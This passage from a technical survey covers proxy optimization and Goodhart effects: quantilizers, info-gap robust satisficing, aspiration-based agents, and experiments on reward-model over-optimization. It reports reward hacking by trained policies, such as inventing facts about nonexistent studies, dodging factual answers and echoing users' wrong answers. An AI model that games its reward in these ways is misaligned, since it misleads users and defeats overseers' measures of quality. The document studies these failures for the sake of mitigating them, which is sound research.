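For example, a person has 100 plans, with proxy values from 1 to 100, and is equally likely to choose any of them. The plan with the highest proxy value has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the others have none. The person's average hidden cost is 10, so their average true value is 50.5 − 10 = 40.5. A maximizer picks the highest plan and gets a true value of −900. A quantilizer that samples from the top ten has an average hidden cost of 100, which equals the bound, and an average true value of −4.5. One that samples from the top half has an average hidden cost of 20 and an average true value of 55.5, which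 is higher than the person's.

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost. The hidden cost might fall entirely on any single option, so a strategy that always keeps within 1/f times the trusted cost cannot make any option more than 1/f times as likely as D does. The highest average proxy value within that limit comes from giving options their maximum allowed probability in order of proxy value, starting with the highest, as a quantilizer does.

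This can be restated as an info-gap model. Let the set at horizon h contain every hidden cost function whose average under D is at most h. For a strategy that picks option q with probability S(q), the worst case puts the whole cost on the option with the highest ratio S(q)/D(q). If that highest ratio is M, the strategy loses up to hM, and its robustness is

(average proxy value − r_c) / M

For a quantilizer, M is 1/f. For a maximizer that always picks the same one of the hundred plans, M is 100. At a requirement of 50, the maximizer's robustness is 50/100 = 0.5, and the robustness of sampling from the top half is 25.5/2 = 12.75. Sampling is more robust because the hidden costs share a limited budget and cannot all be large at once. If every option could have the full error at once, as in the sets with a fixed w(q), randomizing would not increase robustness.

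The most robust strategy in this model is to sample from the trusted distribution and keep only the options that the proxy rates above the requirement. The robustness of S equals the sum over all options of (S(q)/M) · (P(q) − r_c). Since S(q)/M can't exceed D(q), the sum is largest when S(q)/M equals D(q) for every option with a proxy value above r_c and zero for the rest. Robust satisficing with this info-gap model is therefore quantilization, and the requirement determines the fraction. With the hundred plans, a requirement of 50 means sampling from the top half. A requirement of 90 means sampling from the top ten, with a robustness of only 0.55, and a requirement of 100 leaves no robustness.

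### Limits of the quantilizer's guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the trusted distribution is safe on average. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee also requires that the hidden part of the value can only lower the total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when it can also raise the total.

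If hidden effects can also be benefits of up to b, the quantilizer's guarantee worsens by b(1 − f)/f, because benefits elsewhere can offset a larger cost at the top. Suppose 99 of the hundred plans have a hidden benefit of 5 each and the highest-ranked plan has a hidden cost of 1,495. The person still loses 10 on average, but a quantilizer that samples from the top ten now loses 145 on average instead of 100.

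Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden harms can't exceed some fixed amount, either the maximizer or imitation of the trusted distribution gives the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in between. The maximizer's guarantee is its proxy value minus that fixed amount, as it is with a constant w. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

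Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the first, a car had to reach a finishing line but got its reward for being far to the right, and the reward-maximizing agent parked on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot got its reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. The quantilizer with the smallest fraction, 1%, also did much better than imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The results are mixed, particularly because the theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximate true quantilizers, and that they were trained on samples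 of human play and not the distribution itself.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for a different source of error, where a few states display a false reward. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its average regret is close to zero if the corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the whole, because it will probably settle in an uncorrupted one. An agent that sought the highest observed reward might well settle in a corrupt state even if there were only one.

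Repeated choices weaken the bound. An agent that samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. This makes the bound useless if the damage depends on the sequence as a whole, but if each step adds damage regardless of what came before, the total is still at most 10 times the trusted total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of the second kind to extend quantilization to agents that move between a finite number of states, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy about as easily as ordinary optimization would.

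MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility, and that their performance depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. That distribution plays the same role as w(q). Under the hidden-cost model, an option with probability D(q) could have a hidden cost of up to h/D(q), so the rarer an option is, the less the agent trusts the proxy about it. A record of what people do is much easier to get than an estimate of how wrong a proxy might be about options nobody has tried. But it measures how unusual an option is, which may not match how dangerous it is. For example, a new and better medical treatment is also rare under the old distribution.

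### Aspiration-based agents

Quantilizers still prefer more proxy value, and robust satisficers prefer more robustness. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have been designing AI agents that do not maximize any measure of how the world turns out. In the simplest version, the agent has a model of its environment and a target for some total, such as a number of apples. It tries to make the expected total equal to the target. A satisficer would aim for at least the target, so it might still choose the maximum.

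The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state. If the model is right, the agent can achieve any target between those limits. At each step it picks one action that can deliver the current target or less and another that can deliver the target or more, and randomizes between them so that the expected total equals the target. It then adjusts the target for the state it reaches.

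Suppose an agent can walk to a market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take a bus, which does so two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If its target is an average of 4 apples, it can walk, then buy three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3. If its target is an average of 3 and it takes the bus, it has to average 4.5 apples when it arrives in time, to make up for the times when it gets none.

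The difference from robust satisficing is clearest if the walk might fail with a probability of up to h. An agent that needs an average of at least 3 apples and wants the greatest robustness will walk and always buy six, which meets the requirement for failure probabilities up to 0.5. Buying an average of 4 meets it only up to 0.25. An agent with more powerful options might hire ten shoppers, or close the roads so nothing could delay it. A modest requirement doesn't prevent this, because the agent maximizes robustness without limit. An agent with a target of exactly 4 gains nothing by overshooting.

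However, a target of exactly 4 for the expected total has zero robustness to errors in the model, because the average falls below 4 if the walk can fail even occasionally. That may not matter if the target was only approximate, and Heitzig's group also considers target intervals.

A target for an average doesn't rule out extreme actions, either. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target, on average, by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore need further criteria, such as limits on how much the agent changes its environment or how unusual its behaviour can be. They can apply these because many policies usually meet a target, while only one or a few usually achieve a maximum. Ben-Haim uses this freedom to gain tolerance for error in the model, whereas Heitzig's group uses it to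 keep the agent's behaviour ordinary, which could help even when the designers have not worked out how the proxy might fail.

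## Experiments on over-optimized reward models

Chatbot developers routinely optimize an imperfect proxy, so researchers can measure how far the proxy drifts from the goal. The proxy is a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the network to score the preferred response higher. Usually, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to write responses that score highly.

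Asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, so most experiments use a larger reward model instead. This "gold" model supplies the comparisons that train the proxy, and its score counts as the true reward. The results therefore don't capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### Optimization pressure

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model by generating n responses from the policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy in many small steps that make high-scoring responses more likely.

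Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the KL divergence (the relative entropy in Lanzani's model) of the optimized policy from the original. For each response the optimized policy writes, they take the logarithm of how many times as likely the response has become, then average. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% makes each of those responses 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie, which gives 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

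### The true score rises and then falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the experiment that most later studies follow, and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with these curves:

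- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

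Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

That gap is the shortfall, and it grows even while the policy is still improving. The drop from the peak is a regret, measured against the best policy reached during optimization. The full regret would be larger if some other policy could have done better. The zeroing theorem is consistent with the shortfall but does not predict its size.

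The gold and proxy score curves bear on the shape of w(q), the possible error of the proxy about each option. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, say as ad. Subtracting the best-of-n gold curve leaves an error of (a − α)d + βd², which grows faster than the proxy score. That is the condition under which an info-gap analysis gives a reason to stop short of the extreme. However, this error occurred with a particular gold model and is not a bound on what could occur. The curves also don't show a guaranteed reward, because they compare different policies under a single true error. The fall in the gold score doesn't illustrate the trade-off theorem, which keeps one option fixed and raises the requirement.

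### Results from 2026

A shortfall is also common in more recent experiments, but they differ on how much true reward is lost. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two small policies against each of two equally accurate reward models for 600 steps, with a penalty for KL divergence. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched in the gold score. In one run this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so on these measurements the loss is nearly all shortfall. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with limiting the loss, since a run with a looser penalty lost more.

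But an average over ordinary prompts can hide a large loss on unusual ones. On factual questions, one policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. It had learned to explain how to look up the answer, because its reward model gave such responses high scores. The other reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% before.

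The true score fell substantially in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where one policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. On the usual Elo scale, the later policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one. The paper cautions that this drop shows divergence from a reference model and may not mean that people would judge the quality to be lower.

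*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response should meet. On medical questions unlike the training prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The loss can also begin almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence in the training log was still only 0.007, which gave little warning of the fall. That figure may not be comparable with the values above, because logs often average KL divergence over words or word fragments.

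A proxy can also produce a shortfall with no regret. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so optimizing it harder does no damage.

Retraining the proxy on fresh information about the true reward helps, though the benefit may not last. If a developer retrains it k times during optimization, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of βd log k in true reward, assuming that α and β stay the same each time. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that such updates realigned the proxy with the true reward. But when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps of every update. Proxies that also learned from written feedback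 were less prone to this.

Wang and colleagues tried occasional audits, which replace the proxy score with the gold score and subtract a fine if the two differ by a large amount. For the same expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines.

### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can be nearly perfect on average and still lead to high regret. Suppose a policy has 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores every response correctly except one with a true value of 0, which it scores at 2, so its average error is 0.0002. Best-of-100 sampling rarely draws the bad response, and its chosen responses have an average true value of about 0.98. Best-of-10,000 draws it 63% of the time, and the average falls to about 0.37.

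Average error on the training data weights each response by how often the original policy writes it, and optimization changes those frequencies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where strong optimization moves policies into regions that the training data barely cover. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy optimized on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a policy optimized on a deliberately pessimistic one succeeds. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover enough of the relevant responses.

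Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of σ, the policy's KL divergence is at most K, and M comparisons are available. They prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

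They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score from best-of-n grew about as fast as √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted the data about equally well.

In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use the average true reward given the comparisons as the proxy, which is the same kind of corrected estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. A policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy score, so a larger K can't lower either. The falls in true reward in the experiments must therefore come from reward models that don't estimate this average correctly, for instance because they give confident scores to responses unlike those in their training data.

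*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. But under certain conditions, an agent maximizing a proxy built from little information can still improve on the starting point if its capabilities are constrained enough.

### Geometry and early stopping

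Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimized for a proxy reward. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a region with flat walls, and each reward function is a direction in which reward increases. Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a wall, then along the wall. Before the wall, true reward rises as long as the true and proxy directions are less than 90° apart, but along the wall it may fall.

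For example, let a policy be a point (x, y) with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 2. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so their directions are about 53° apart. Starting from (0, 0), optimization reaches the wall x = 1 at (1, 0.5), where the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. Since x can't increase further, optimization then follows the wall to (1, 2), and the proxy rises to 4 while the true reward falls to 0.

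Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them.

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction, where θ is the largest angle that the true reward might make with the proxy. In the example, the gain per unit is about 2.24 before the wall and 1 along it, so the rule stops at the wall if θ is more than about 27°. The true rewards within θ of the proxy form an info-gap model with the angle as its horizon of uncertainty. A step along the wall has a robustness of about 27°, because it is certain not to reduce true reward if the true reward is within that angle of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use a maximin rule instead of computing robustness. They fix θ and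 choose the stopping point with the best worst case.

The rule prevented a fall in every simulation, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true reward in the example were 2x + y/2, only about 13° from the proxy, stopping at the wall would earn 2.25, while continuing would earn 3. If θ is set too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret, but it can be loose. With both directions scaled to length 1, the bound for stopping at the wall in the first example is 1.57, while the actual regret is 0.22.

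### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence restrains a policy less than a quantilizer does, because a quantilizer caps how much likelier any single response can become, while the KL limit caps only an average over responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, the policy's true reward may be no higher than before.

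Suppose the proxy reward overrates one in a billion of the original policy's responses by at least 1,000. A new policy that writes such responses 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original. If one response in a billion billion is overrated by at least a million, writing such responses once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, adding 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

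The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. One model with 7 billion parameters gave scores that were close to normally distributed on 16,000 responses from a chatbot. In a search for sequences of text with unusually high scores, the best one they found scored only 1.9 above the chatbot's average. The chatbot was very unlikely to write that sequence, so using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 while bringing the KL divergence to about 13. A more powerful search might have found worse cases.

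The guarantee that optimization keeps helping when errors are light-tailed also assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent, which would explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

A variant of their own example shows how dependence matters. Let true values be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the others have no error. The proxy is then unbiased at every true value. Responses with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, but for scores of at least 3 the average is only 0.34, because mediocre responses with lucky errors far outnumber truly excellent ones. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 under extreme selection. It should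 tend to 1, since selection also favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

### Measuring the robustness of a trained policy

None of these studies measures info-gap robustness as a function of the true reward that a policy must earn. The closest is a training method that Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. They calculate how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change to reverse this effect. That amount is the distance between the response's score and the group's average score, divided by the distance between its internal features and the group's average features.

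The robustness value is a margin (how far a response scores from the average) divided by a sensitivity (how far its features are from the group's), and the sets of possible final layers form an info-gap model. If two responses both score 0.6 above average, but one's features are 2 from the group's and the other's are 6, their robustness values are 0.3 and 0.1, so the method gives less weight to the second, more unusual response. The gold model usually scored the method's responses higher than those from the alternatives that Ono and colleagues tested. But the method only requires that one training step keep its direction for one response. A policy could meet this requirement at every step and still end up with a low true reward if no small change to the final layer could represent the reward model's error.

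A direct test could use saved versions of a policy from one training run. Before looking at any gold scores, the researchers would choose a w for each response, perhaps based on its distance from the training data or on how much several reward models disagree about it. If the proxy scores of all responses can be wrong at once, each by up to h times the response's w, a version's robustness at a requirement r_c is the amount by which its average proxy score exceeds r_c, divided by its average w.

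Suppose three versions have average proxy scores of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0, and average w of 0.5, 1 and 2. At a requirement of 0.5, their robustness values are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.75, so the middle version is the most robust. At a requirement of 1.4, the values are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so the last version is the most robust. The researchers would then repeat the run with many different gold models, or with groups of people, and count how often each version met the requirement. Robust satisficing would be useful here if the version it selected met the requirement more often than both the version with the highest proxy score and a version stopped at a fixed KL divergence.

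The experiment could not refute zeroing or the trade-off, because both would follow from the chosen sets whatever the gold scores were. It would test whether w describes the errors that reward models make. Disagreement between reward models may be a poor measure of those errors, because the models can make the same ones. Both of Wang and colleagues' reward models scored responses that repeated a user's wrong answer about as highly as responses that didn't. A w based on their disagreement would probably have been small for those responses, even though the proxy was badly wrong about them.
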